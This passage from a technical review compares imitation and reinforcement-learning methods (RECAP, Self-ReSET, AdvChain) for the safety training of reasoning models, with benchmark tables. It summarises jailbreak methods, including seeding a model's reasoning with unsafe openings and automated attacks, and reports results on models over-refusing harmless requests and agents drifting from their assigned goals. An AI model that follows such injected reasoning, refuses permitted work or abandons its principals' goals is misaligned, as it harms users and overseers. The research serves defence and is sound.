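| + imitation | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 95.5% | 74.7% | 42.6% |
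| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 96.4% | 75.2% | 44.1% |

The first two columns measure safety, and the other four measure reasoning. Reinforcement learning gave better safety scores than imitation on both models, with a clear advantage of 0.07 on AIR-Bench, a set of requests based on regulations and company policies. It also did better on seven of the eight reasoning comparisons, mostly by small margins. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so even the largest difference there is less than one problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse after reinforcement learning than before.

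Both methods used the same requests, but imitation trained the model on R1's text, while reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on a great deal of other data about good and bad responses. The difference in results could therefore come from the reward model, from training on the model's own states, or from both. AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, so a model that became more likely to refuse any request would also score higher, and the experiment did not test for over-refusal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no models above 8 billion parameters and no targeted attacks.

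They also tested how each kind of training affects reflection. They collected reflective passages from the original R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and ran all three versions of the model on them. They then measured entropy, the uncertainty about the next token, at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively".

| | Harmful requests (AttaQ) | Maths problems (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.24 bits | 3.12 bits |
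| After imitation | 0.12 bits | 2.73 bits |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.09 bits | 3.00 bits |

For a choice between two tokens, 0.24 bits corresponds to odds of about 96 to 4, and 0.09 bits to about 99 to 1. Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration while leaving mathematical exploration largely intact. But low entropy shows only that the model is certain, and it could be certain of something unsafe. Most of the drop in entropy on harmful requests also occurred with imitation training. The researchers link the lower entropy on maths after imitation to worse reasoning, but on these AIME problems the imitation-trained model scored slightly higher than the original.

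### Openly harmful and disguised requests

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* includes a better-matched comparison, as a baseline for a method that starts some rollouts from bad openings. The researchers trained two models by imitation and by DAPO on the same 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that might cause over-refusal, and 3,000 maths problems. In DAPO, the models wrote 16 rollouts per prompt, and the prompt and rollout together could be at most 8,000 tokens long.

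| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: before | Imitation | DAPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: before | Imitation | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.83 | 73.48 | 96.81 | 68.69 | 85.43 | 99.04 |
| StrongREJECT with a bad opening | 45.05 | 57.51 | 79.23 | 49.20 | 59.11 | 80.51 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 71.60 | 72.90 | 34.40 | 70.03 | 77.60 |
| Fortress | 60.83 | 74.25 | 68.86 | 57.91 | 74.54 | 67.85 |
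| Helpfulness on XSTest | 90.40 | 80.00 | 78.00 | 96.00 | 90.00 | 96.80 |

*Scores out of 100; higher is better*

On StrongREJECT's openly harmful requests, DAPO removed most of the failures that remained after imitation. On WildJailbreak, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well after DAPO as after imitation. On Fortress, a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts, both models were safer after imitation than after DAPO. DAPO did not consistently reduce over-refusal, since only the larger model answered more of XSTest's harmless questions after DAPO than after imitation.

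The test with a bad opening starts the model's reasoning with the first 200 words of a trace by the least safe model in the same family. This helps separate the model's ability to avoid unsafe reasoning from its ability to recover from it. The ordinary failure rate is $h = b \times c$, where $b$ is the chance of an unsafe turn and $c$ is the chance of failing to recover. If these openings resemble the model's own unsafe turns, the failure rate after a bad opening is a rough estimate of $c$, and dividing $h$ by this estimate gives $b$.

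| | $b$, unsafe turn | $c$, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, imitation | 62% | 42% |
| 8B model, DAPO | 15% | 21% |
| 14B model, imitation | 36% | 41% |
| 14B model, DAPO | 5% | 19% |

By this estimate, DAPO halved the chance of failing to recover, as expected if practice in the model's own states helps. But it reduced unsafe turns even more, so most of the improvement on ordinary requests probably came from fewer bad openings. About a fifth of bad openings still led to harmful answers.

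The weak results on disguised requests may reflect the choice of training prompts. The harmful ones came from BeaverTails, which consists largely of plain questions, so few rollouts would have begun with a disguised request. Sun and colleagues did include jailbreaks in their pool of requests, and GRPO did better than imitation of STAR-1 on WildJailbreak at all three model sizes (99% to 90% on the 7-billion-parameter model). On plain StrongREJECT requests, however, imitation did better at all three sizes (99% to 92% on the same model). The two methods may have used different data in these tests, but the reversal suggests that the starting prompts matter a great deal. Nam and colleagues' experiments with planted mistakes also suggested this.

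However, missing prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because imitation in the DAPO comparison used the same plain questions and protected models at least as well on Fortress.

Chen and colleagues' results also vary by model. Their figures for imitation are the same as those Lee and colleagues obtained with LoRA, a setting in which STAR-1 performed unusually badly.

| Combined failure rate | Before | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | GRPO |
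|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 20.4% | 5.1% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.4% | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.7% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 24.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.1% | 13.6% | 19.1% | 16.1% |

GRPO beat ThinkSafe's self-written examples on the two R1-distilled models but not on Qwen3. Lee and colleagues also found ThinkSafe safer than GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO made R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuse 26% of harmless requests. Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 32% on StrongREJECT but fell on the other two tests, which suggests an unstable run or an error in the table.

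Chen and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which *Beyond SFT* did not. Four automated methods, including GCG and PAIR, succeeded 11.8% of the time on average after GRPO, 6.6% after ThinkSafe and 1.3% after Beacon. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports poor robustness after both imitation and reinforcement learning, and attributes it partly to models relying on superficial cues in the format and wording of prompts.

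Reinforcement learning seems able to change late reasoning. Sun and colleagues measured how far the next-token probabilities of their SAVeR²-trained model differed from the original model's at each position. On harmful requests, the difference stayed large well into the response, whereas the gap between OPSA's teacher and student was concentrated in the first 30 tokens. But SAVeR² also trains models to follow a set pattern of safety analysis, so part of the late difference may be stylistic.

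### Does the judge see the trace?

Developers of reasoning models already combine imitation with reinforcement learning, but they differ on whether the judge should score the reasoning trace. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI hides the trace from the judge to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek scored harmlessness on both the trace and the answer, but helpfulness on the answer only.

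According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), most later methods collect safe traces and train models to imitate them, with or without reinforcement learning afterwards. For example, the alignment expert in the 2026 Beam pipeline was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for 500 steps on 1,024 processors. GPT-4o scored whether the trace included an assessment of the request's safety, whether the whole response was free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agreed, and whether the answer offered useful alternatives. On *Beyond Safe Answers*, which scores traces and answers separately, the share of adequate traces rose from 38% to 73%, and the share of safe answers rose from 95% to 99%. The model's score on MMLU, a test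 of general knowledge, fell by 1.3 points.

| Training | Does the safety judge score the trace? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's deliberative alignment | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues | Yes, together with the answer |
| DAPO in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* | No |
| SAVeR² | Yes, with several separate scores |
| Beacon | Yes |

What a model can learn about recovery depends on what the judge scores. If the judge scores only the answer, a trace that starts badly but ends in a refusal receives full reward, so training reinforces the recovery. If the judge also scores the trace, it may penalise the same response for its bad start, which teaches the model to avoid bad starts but reinforces recovering from them less.

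### Is judging easier than writing?

Reinforcement learning might beat imitation even if exposure bias did no harm. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that it has an advantage because judging is easier to learn than writing. Similarly, it is easier to check whether a route through a maze hits a wall than to know which way to turn at every junction.

The paper first gives a reason to expect online training to have no advantage over offline training. An offline method trains the language model directly on people's comparisons of pairs of responses. An online method first trains a reward model on those comparisons, then uses it to score new responses from the language model. The scores contain no information that was not already in the comparisons.

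Under ideal conditions, both methods even produce the same model. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that best fits the comparisons, and suppose the reward model is exactly as flexible as the policy, so that the best reward is $\log P_{\hat\pi}(y)$. With a bonus for entropy $H$, reinforcement learning then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log P_{\hat\pi}(y)\big] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}\big[P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\hat\pi}\big],$$

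which is greatest when $\pi = \hat\pi$. The reward model and all the sampling have led back to the policy that offline training would have found.

In practice, online training did better. Swamy and colleagues trained small models to summarise text both online and offline, using the same data, starting model, loss and number of updates. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. The online models' summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline models' summaries across a range of dataset sizes.

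The researchers then tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make training easier. The advantage also remained when all the data came from one model, which is evidence against the idea that it comes from training reward models on more varied data. Reward models much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries picked summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Learning a simple reward model first would narrow the search to policies it scores highly.

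This explanation predicts that online training has no advantage when judging is as hard as writing, and two experiments support it. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by only about one point. It gave no improvement when summaries were scored by their overlap with a human-written one, because a judge would need to know the human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

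Neither result rules out exposure bias. A two-word summary is too short for errors to compound, so both explanations predict the same outcome. In the overlap experiment, the reward model could not score new summaries reliably. DAgger would also fail if its expert recommended bad actions, even if the data covered the learner's states well.

Swamy and colleagues also doubt that DAgger's usual justification applies to language models, because a model cannot learn to recover unless it has a way to backtrack. This objection is reasonable for short summaries, but reasoning models can reject an earlier thought in the next sentence. After bad openings, the DAPO models did this more often than the imitation-trained models.

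Judging safety is easy in simple cases. Yong and Bach's models recognised requests as harmful and then fulfilled them. But writing a refusal is also easy, so the difference in difficulty between judging and writing may be small for plain requests. DAPO nevertheless had its largest advantage over imitation on these requests. The difference should be larger for requests that need a long, careful answer that is both safe and useful.

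The two explanations differ on whether fresh rollouts are necessary. If a good judge provides most of the benefit, selecting the best responses from a fixed set should work nearly as well as reinforcement learning. ThinkSafe does roughly this, and its success on Qwen3 favours the judging explanation, although its instruction to refuse also helped. On the R1-distilled models, GRPO, which uses fresh rollouts, did better than ThinkSafe. This fits the exposure bias explanation, but there the two methods also differed in how they obtained safe responses.

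## Can training cover states the model rarely reaches by itself?

On-policy training covers only what the current model does on the training prompts, within the length limit for rollouts. It may leave out longer traces, text from tools, hostile input, and flawed reasoning that the model seldom writes. Researchers can widen coverage by starting some rollouts from flawed reasoning that another model wrote. In experiments, this made models much better at recovering from bad openings, and it also improved their resistance to ordinary jailbreaks. However, the traces were mostly short, and there is little evidence on long traces or agents.

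### What on-policy data leaves out

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the average number of times that a rollout from the policy $\pi$ passes through state $s$. The on-policy loss is then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\ell_\theta(s).$$

A state that the model almost never reaches has almost no weight in this sum, however badly the model would behave there. If a model starts planning a harmful answer in one rollout out of 1,000, training on 1,000 harmful requests with 16 rollouts each would include only about 16 such starts, and fewer as the model improves. In the formula $h = b \times c$, on-policy training can push $b$, the chance of an unsafe turn, close to zero while hardly changing $c$, the chance of failing to recover.

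Neglecting states that the model rarely reaches in training does little harm if it meets the same conditions in use, because those states are then rare in use too. But an attacker may word a request in a new way or supply part of the model's reasoning. An agent's context also includes web pages and program output that the model did not write, and its task may run longer than any training rollout.

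### Continuing a less safe model's reasoning

The bad openings in the DAPO comparison were part of a wider test in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, which shows that such states matter. Six models continued from the first 200 words that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote for each StrongREJECT request, and GPT-4o judged their final answers. The researchers then repeated the test with openings from the family's safest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

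| Model | No supplied opening | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14% | 13% | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68% | 48% | 69% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 35% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95% | 77% | 84% |

*Share of safe answers*

The unsafe openings lowered the average safety score of the four larger R1-distilled models from 58% to 37%. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell the most, and it ended up less safe than the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

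Supplying an opening does no harm in itself, since the scores of the smallest and largest R1-distilled models stayed about the same when they continued their own openings. Unfamiliar style is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the largest model's openings were unfamiliar to the smaller models too, but made them safer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking became less safe even with those openings, probably because its own reasoning is safer still. The models mostly continued in the direction of the opening they received. The same happened in mathematics, where openings from the smallest model lowered the largest one's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90% to 83%.

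After ordinary on-policy training with DAPO, about a fifth of bad openings still led to harmful answers. As with self-conditioning, this does not prove that the models lacked practice in recovery.

### Earlier ways to demonstrate recovery

Robotics researchers had already collected examples of recovery without letting the learner act. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) added random noise to the expert's controls during demonstrations, so the recordings showed the expert correcting the resulting errors.

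The noise works best if it leads to the kinds of states that the learner's own mistakes would. DART therefore estimates the learner's errors and adjusts the noise to match. When the learner chooses from a fixed set of actions, the estimated noise rate is

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s_t)\neq\pi^*(s_t)\}\Big],$$

the average rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert. If they disagree 3% of the time, noise should replace 3% of the expert's actions.

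DART matched DAgger on four simulated movement tasks. With human teachers, a robot that had to clear a path to a bottle succeeded 79% of the time when trained with DART and 49% when trained with behaviour cloning. A higher noise setting reduced DART's success rate to 72%, possibly because the teachers found the extra noise hard to cope with.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, applied a similar idea to chat models. They argued that safety training mainly changes a response's first few tokens. For a harmful response $h$ to request $x$,

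$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful response to zero by reducing only the probability of its first token. The model might still continue the response every time if it were given that token. People rarely write demonstrations that begin with harmful text and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rarely trains this behavior either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never receives a penalty for what it would do after another opening.

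Qi and colleagues built 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time an example was drawn in training, the refusal followed up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the loss covered only the refusal. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate fell from 57% to 4.5% when it had to continue from 40 harmful tokens. The harmful answers in the examples broke off abruptly, and the examples did not read like natural text. The model also wrote no reasoning trace.

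### How RECAP works

RECAP, the method in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, applies this idea to reasoning traces and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to recover.

1. A weakly aligned model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes reasoning for each harmful training request. A safety classifier helps to select unsafe traces, and the first 500 words become the bad opening.
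2. For harmless requests, an overcautious model writes openings that lean towards refusal.
3. Half of these requests start with such an opening. The other half, and all the maths problems in the training mix, start normally.
4. The policy writes the rest of the trace and the answer, 16 times for each request.
5. A judge scores only the answer, and DAPO updates the policy using only the tokens that the policy wrote.

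Leaving out DAPO's limits on the size of each update, response $i$ with an opening of $\ell$ tokens contributes

$$A_i \sum_{t=\ell+1}^{|y_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

The sum starts after the opening because otherwise a successful recovery would also make the bad reasoning in the opening more probable. The starting state is off-policy, but the model's own choices determine every later state.

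Bad openings may also make training more informative, because DAPO discards groups in which every response does well. After DAPO, the 8-billion-parameter model answered safely 97% of the time normally and 79% of the time after a bad opening. As an illustration, if every request were equally difficult, these rates would give both safe and harmful responses in about 40% of groups of 16 without bad openings and 98% with them.

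| | 8B: DAPO | 8B: RECAP | 14B: DAPO | 14B: RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 96.81 | 99.68 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongREJECT with a bad opening | 79.23 | 98.70 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 72.90 | 88.75 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Fortress | 68.86 | 86.84 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| Helpfulness on XSTest | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| Helpfulness on harmless Fortress requests | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 97.60 |

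*Scores out of 100; higher is better*

RECAP removed nearly all the failures after bad openings, even though the test openings came from a different model than the training openings. The gains of 12 to 18 points on WildJailbreak and Fortress are more surprising, because the models wrote all their own reasoning in those tests. On Fortress, where DAPO had done worse than imitation, RECAP did better than both.

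RECAP also reduced over-refusal in the smaller model but made little difference in the larger one. The size of the smaller model's gain depends on the baseline. In separate experiments without maths problems, DAPO alone scored 90 to 92 on XSTest, about as high as RECAP did here.

Under more aggressive interference with their reasoning, the RECAP models still answered safely 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the DAPO models. On five jailbreak tests with attacks not used in training, the smaller model scored 79% to 88% for safety after RECAP and 52% to 71% after DAPO.

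RECAP seems to improve recovery more than it prevents bad starts. For the smaller model, the estimate of $c$ falls from 21% after DAPO to 1.3% after RECAP, while that of $b$ rises from 15% to 25%. The estimate of $b$ is very rough, because RECAP's failure rates correspond to only about one and four failures in 313 requests. But the interpretation fits an example in the paper, in which both models were asked how to build a network of hijacked computers. Both began by reasoning about how someone might do it, much like the dangerous opening about identity theft in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test. The RECAP model then stated that this was illegal and refused. On WildJailbreak, RECAP models reconsidered their reasoning in 74% of responses, compared with 44% for DAPO.

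### Which openings help?

The researchers also varied the source, number and length of the openings for the 8-billion-parameter model. In these experiments, only harmful requests received an opening.

| Openings in training | StrongREJECT with a bad opening | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Helpfulness on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source:* none | 82.4 | 63.4 | 70.9 | 92.0 |
| Safe reasoning | 57.8 | 33.9 | 65.9 | 96.6 |
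| Unsafe reasoning | 96.8 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.6 |
| *Share of requests:* none | 87.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 |
| 25% | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| *Length:* 100 words | 93.0 | 73.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| 300 words | 96.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| 500 words | 98.4 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 91.2 |
| 700 words | 97.1 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

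The comparison of opening sources is unusually good evidence that the states a model trains from matter, because the requests and the training algorithm stayed the same. Training with safe openings worked much worse than training with no openings. The model could earn a high score by continuing the safe reasoning it was given, so it didn't practise starting safely or correcting mistakes.

Training with openings from another model worked better than training without them, so the result does not show that the training states must come from the model itself. It also seems to matter little which model wrote the openings. Qwen3-4B scored 91 on WildJailbreak after training with openings from a Qwen-based model and 90 with openings from a small Llama model, compared with 81 after DAPO alone.

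Using bad openings too often makes some results worse, but not all. The researchers suggest that a model which always receives a bad opening doesn't learn to start safely by itself. On the jailbreak tests, using bad openings for all harmful requests was worse than using them for 75%. But it matched or beat using them for half on every safety test, and its clearest drawback was more over-refusal. Openings of 700 words were worse than openings of 500 on every measure except Fortress. The two baselines without openings differ by six points on WildJailbreak, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be noise.

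*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* chooses the prefix length more systematically in mathematics. One version cuts failed solutions at points from which the model still succeeds about half the time, which makes a group of attempts most likely to include both successes and failures.

### Starting from the model's own failures

RECAP's openings stay fixed while the model changes, so they may stop resembling its mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead collects openings from the model's current rollouts. A guard model checks each trace token by token. If it marks two consecutive tokens as unsafe, the program saves the trace up to the first marked token. Later rollouts start from saved openings whenever any are available, and new openings replace the oldest once the store is full.

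| Average safety score on four jailbreak tests | Before | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.1 | 74.9 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0 | 86.3 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 91.9 |

In this comparison, RECAP's advantage over DAPO is only three to five points on the R1-distilled models and disappears on Qwen3-8B. In the original experiments, the gain was about ten points on WildJailbreak with the smaller Qwen3-4B. RECAP's benefit clearly varies, though the developers of a competing method ran the new comparison and their settings may have suited RECAP less well.

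Self-ReSET's results are consistent with the idea that a model learns most from its own mistakes, as DART would suggest. But its openings also end at the first sign of harm, change during training and take priority over ordinary prompts. Any of these differences could explain part of its advantage. Comparing them with old openings from the same model, cut at the same points, would help isolate the effect of using fresh ones.

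Self-ReSET gives the model's rare failures more weight, but it cannot store a failure that the model never produces. Zhang and colleagues tested two R1-distilled models on reasoning from an outside source in which the harmful intent was hard to detect. The models answered safely in 23.5% and 37% of cases after Self-ReSET, 2% and 10.5% after RECAP, and 3% and 1% after DAPO. Some of the Self-ReSET training therefore carried over to unfamiliar states, but the models still failed in most cases.

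### Teaching correction by imitation

*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to correct their own reasoning without reinforcement learning. A teacher model rewrites traces from STAR-1's data to produce 1,000 examples. In 800 of them, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request, then identifies the mistake and ends in a refusal. In the other 200, it starts to refuse a harmless request, then concludes that refusing is unnecessary.

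They designed the method to counter what they call a snowball effect, in which a small mistake grows during a trace. In the traces they studied, the harm scores of the steps rose from below 1.5 to above 4 on a five-point scale. But they had selected traces with safe early steps and harmful final answers, so some rise was almost guaranteed. The rise is therefore weak evidence that early mistakes caused the later ones.

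The training results are more informative.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: STAR-1 | AdvChain | Qwen3-4B: STAR-1 | AdvChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on WildJailbreak | 17.3% | 9.0% | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| Attack success with altered reasoning | 54.7% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 8.7% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 42.0% | 18.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |

With the same number of examples, AdvChain was safer than STAR-1 on all these measures and refused far fewer harmless requests. The test with altered reasoning favours AdvChain, because the altered traces resembled its training examples.

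Unlike RECAP, AdvChain also trains the model to write the flawed passages. This did not make the model less safe, although earlier results on weak vacillation suggested it would. The reason may be that each example explicitly rejects the mistake. Leaving the flawed passages out of the loss, as *STAR-S* does, would show whether training on them does any harm.

AdvChain's scores are not comparable with those of RECAP or Self-ReSET. Before safety training, the same 7-billion-parameter model resisted 74% of WildJailbreak attacks in AdvChain's tests but only 48% in Self-ReSET's. The RECAP paper does compare its method directly with Backtracking, an earlier method that uses imitation and preference training to teach a model to restart its response. After bad openings, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.5 with Backtracking, 79.2 with DAPO and 98.7 with RECAP. This suggests that reinforcement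 learning from bad openings can teach recovery better than examples of restarting do, but the methods differ in several other ways.

### Longer traces and agents

RECAP's experiments provide little evidence about long safety reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model's traces averaged about 200 to 440 tokens on the safety tests, far below the 8,000-token limit in training. After a bad opening, 69% of first corrections came after the first quarter of the new reasoning. But a quarter of a 200-token trace is only 50 tokens, so this does not show that a model can still recover after thousands of tokens.

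Zhang and colleagues also started models from unsafe openings of different lengths and report that Self-ReSET models recovered at a stable rate as the openings got longer. This result is encouraging, but it concerns the length of the opening, and a model may also have to recover after a long task full of other material.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers indirect evidence from ordinary responses. The researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into harmful responses and read the model's activations there. These activations signalled harm more clearly as the responses grew longer. Models may therefore still recognise harm deep into a response, even if they do not act on it. It is still an open question whether the same holds for reasoning traces.

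*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 as agents in a simulated investment fund. The agent's task was to maximise profit, while messages urged it to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to its goal. The other models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking usually continued the drift over the next ten steps. Models with thinking resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently after a long run.

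These results resemble the failures after 200 words of bad reasoning, because models that behaved well from their own starting point often did not recover when they started from another model's. Models could also fail when continuing from their own history. When the researchers changed the goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (without thinking) usually kept pursuing the old one.

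Menon and colleagues tested finished models, so they do not show whether training on bad histories would help. The effect also depended heavily on the environment in a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room. Some failures in the investment task were partial, because models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones. That task let models correct this at any step, which real tasks may not allow.

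## What does on-policy safety training cost?

On-policy training needs more computation than training on fixed examples, because the model must keep writing new responses and another model must score them. In one direct comparison, it took 7 to 12 times as long. It usually lowers reasoning scores by three points or less, about as much as training the model to imitate examples it wrote itself. It also often makes models refuse more harmless requests. Researchers know least about its effect on the reasoning trace, which developers may need to read to catch a model misbehaving.

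### Computing time

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two on-policy methods on Qwen3-0.6B, using two H100 processors. GRPO got its rewards from a safety classifier. On-policy self-distillation used a copy of the model prompted to refuse harmful requests.

| Method | Hours | Combined failure rate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 48.2% | 45.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.65% | 43.97% |
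| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 3.45 | 26.4% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0% | 45.7% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9% | 45.7% |

*Lower failure rates are better. ThinkSafe's hours include writing the data.*

Self-distillation took 34 hours longer than ThinkSafe. Its combined failure rate was less than one point lower, but its reasoning score was 1.7 points higher. On harmless requests, the KL variant trains the model to match the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only imitating the token in the text. On this model, that preserved reasoning almost as well as on-policy training did, without any new rollouts.

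A count of operations gives some idea of how these ratios would change with model size. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading or writing it. Suppose each method makes three passes over the same requests, with responses of equal length:

- Fixed data costs 1 unit per token for writing and 9 for training, or 10 in total.
- On-policy distillation costs 5 units per pass (1 to write, 1 for the teacher to read and 3 to train), or 15 in total.
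- GRPO with eight rollouts per request costs 32 units per pass, or 96 in total, before the judge's work.

The number of parameters cancels out of these ratios. By this count, distillation should take 1.5 times as long as training on fixed data, not 12 times. The software probably accounted for much of the measured time. Lee and colleagues wrote their own distillation program, which compared the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every position.

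The judge also adds relatively more computation to GRPO when the student is small. Llama-Guard-3 has 8 billion parameters, 13 times as many as the student, so judging a response took more computation than writing it. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the same judge would be a quarter of the student's size. All the methods compared trained only small LoRA adapters, which limit how far a model can change. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much computation on-policy training would need on a large model.

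Even among small models, the time required can differ greatly from 37 hours. *EOPSA* distilled Qwen3-1.7B, a model almost three times as large, with only 6,400 rollouts. Generating them took 0.42 hours on two H200 processors with a 1,024-token limit. After a run of the same size with a 4,096-token limit, 83.5% of the model's responses were safe, compared with 79.5% for ThinkSafe, which used a much larger set of fixed examples under its official settings.

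Adjusting the rollout limit during training reduced the writing time further, to 0.28 hours. EOPSA restricted the loss to about 1% as many tokens as ordinary distillation used, but training time fell by only 28% because the model still has to process the whole rollout.

The extra compute can also distort comparisons between methods. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes attempts to make reasoning traces easier to monitor in models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Imitation training used four passes over the data, while reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation used one each because of the compute needed to write and score rollouts. The judge for reinforcement learning had 122 billion parameters, although it used only about 10 billion for each token.

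### Reasoning ability

The term "safety tax" comes from a 2025 paper of that name by Huang and colleagues. The paper's DirectRefusal training recipe places a short fixed trace before each refusal. In Xie and colleagues' tests, s1.1-7B lost 39 points on reasoning after training on examples of this kind. The loss was much smaller when Lee and colleagues trained other models on such examples using LoRA. Qwen3-0.6B lost 4.3 points and R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 4.7, while Qwen3-8B gained 1.9. However, after this training Qwen3-8B refused 38% of XSTest's harmless requests and Qwen3-0.6B refused 84%, which reasoning tests don't measure.

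The loss in reasoning ability also depends on what the training examples contain. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless requests. After training on these examples, Qwen3-4B scored 57.8% on reasoning, compared with 77.2% when the refusals included reasoning. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may have destabilised the model's reasoning, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

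*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a reason to expect on-policy training to cause a smaller loss of existing abilities. When models trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning forgot less of what they could do before. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. The choice of algorithm affected forgetting only by changing this divergence.

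On-policy training tends to keep the divergence small because it reinforces responses that the model already writes. In the earlier example of a model with two kinds of refusal, the closest safe distribution had a divergence of about 1.6, compared with 3.9 for demonstrations that always used an apologetic refusal. If reinforcement learning made the model always give its blunt refusal, which it originally wrote 18% of the time, the divergence would be $-\ln 0.18 \approx 1.7$.

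If divergence is what matters, off-policy training that stays close to the original model should also cause little forgetting. The result for ThinkSafe with a KL term fits this prediction. But a small divergence on one kind of request does not guarantee that other abilities survive. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much a model's average score on harmless requests can change:

$$|\text{change in score}| \;\le\; (1-\alpha) + \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

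$\alpha$ is the share of the original model's responses that the safety filter accepts, and $\delta$ is the divergence that remains between those accepted responses and the trained model. For Qwen3-8B, $1-\alpha$ is only 0.0074, but if $\delta$ were 0.02, the score could still change by almost 11 points. Because $\delta$ adds up over a whole response, a value of 0.02 over 2,000 tokens would require an almost perfect match at every token. The limit on the score change applies only to requests like those in training.

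In practice, on-policy training often causes some loss. *EOPSA* includes a comparison of six methods on four tests of mathematics, science and coding.

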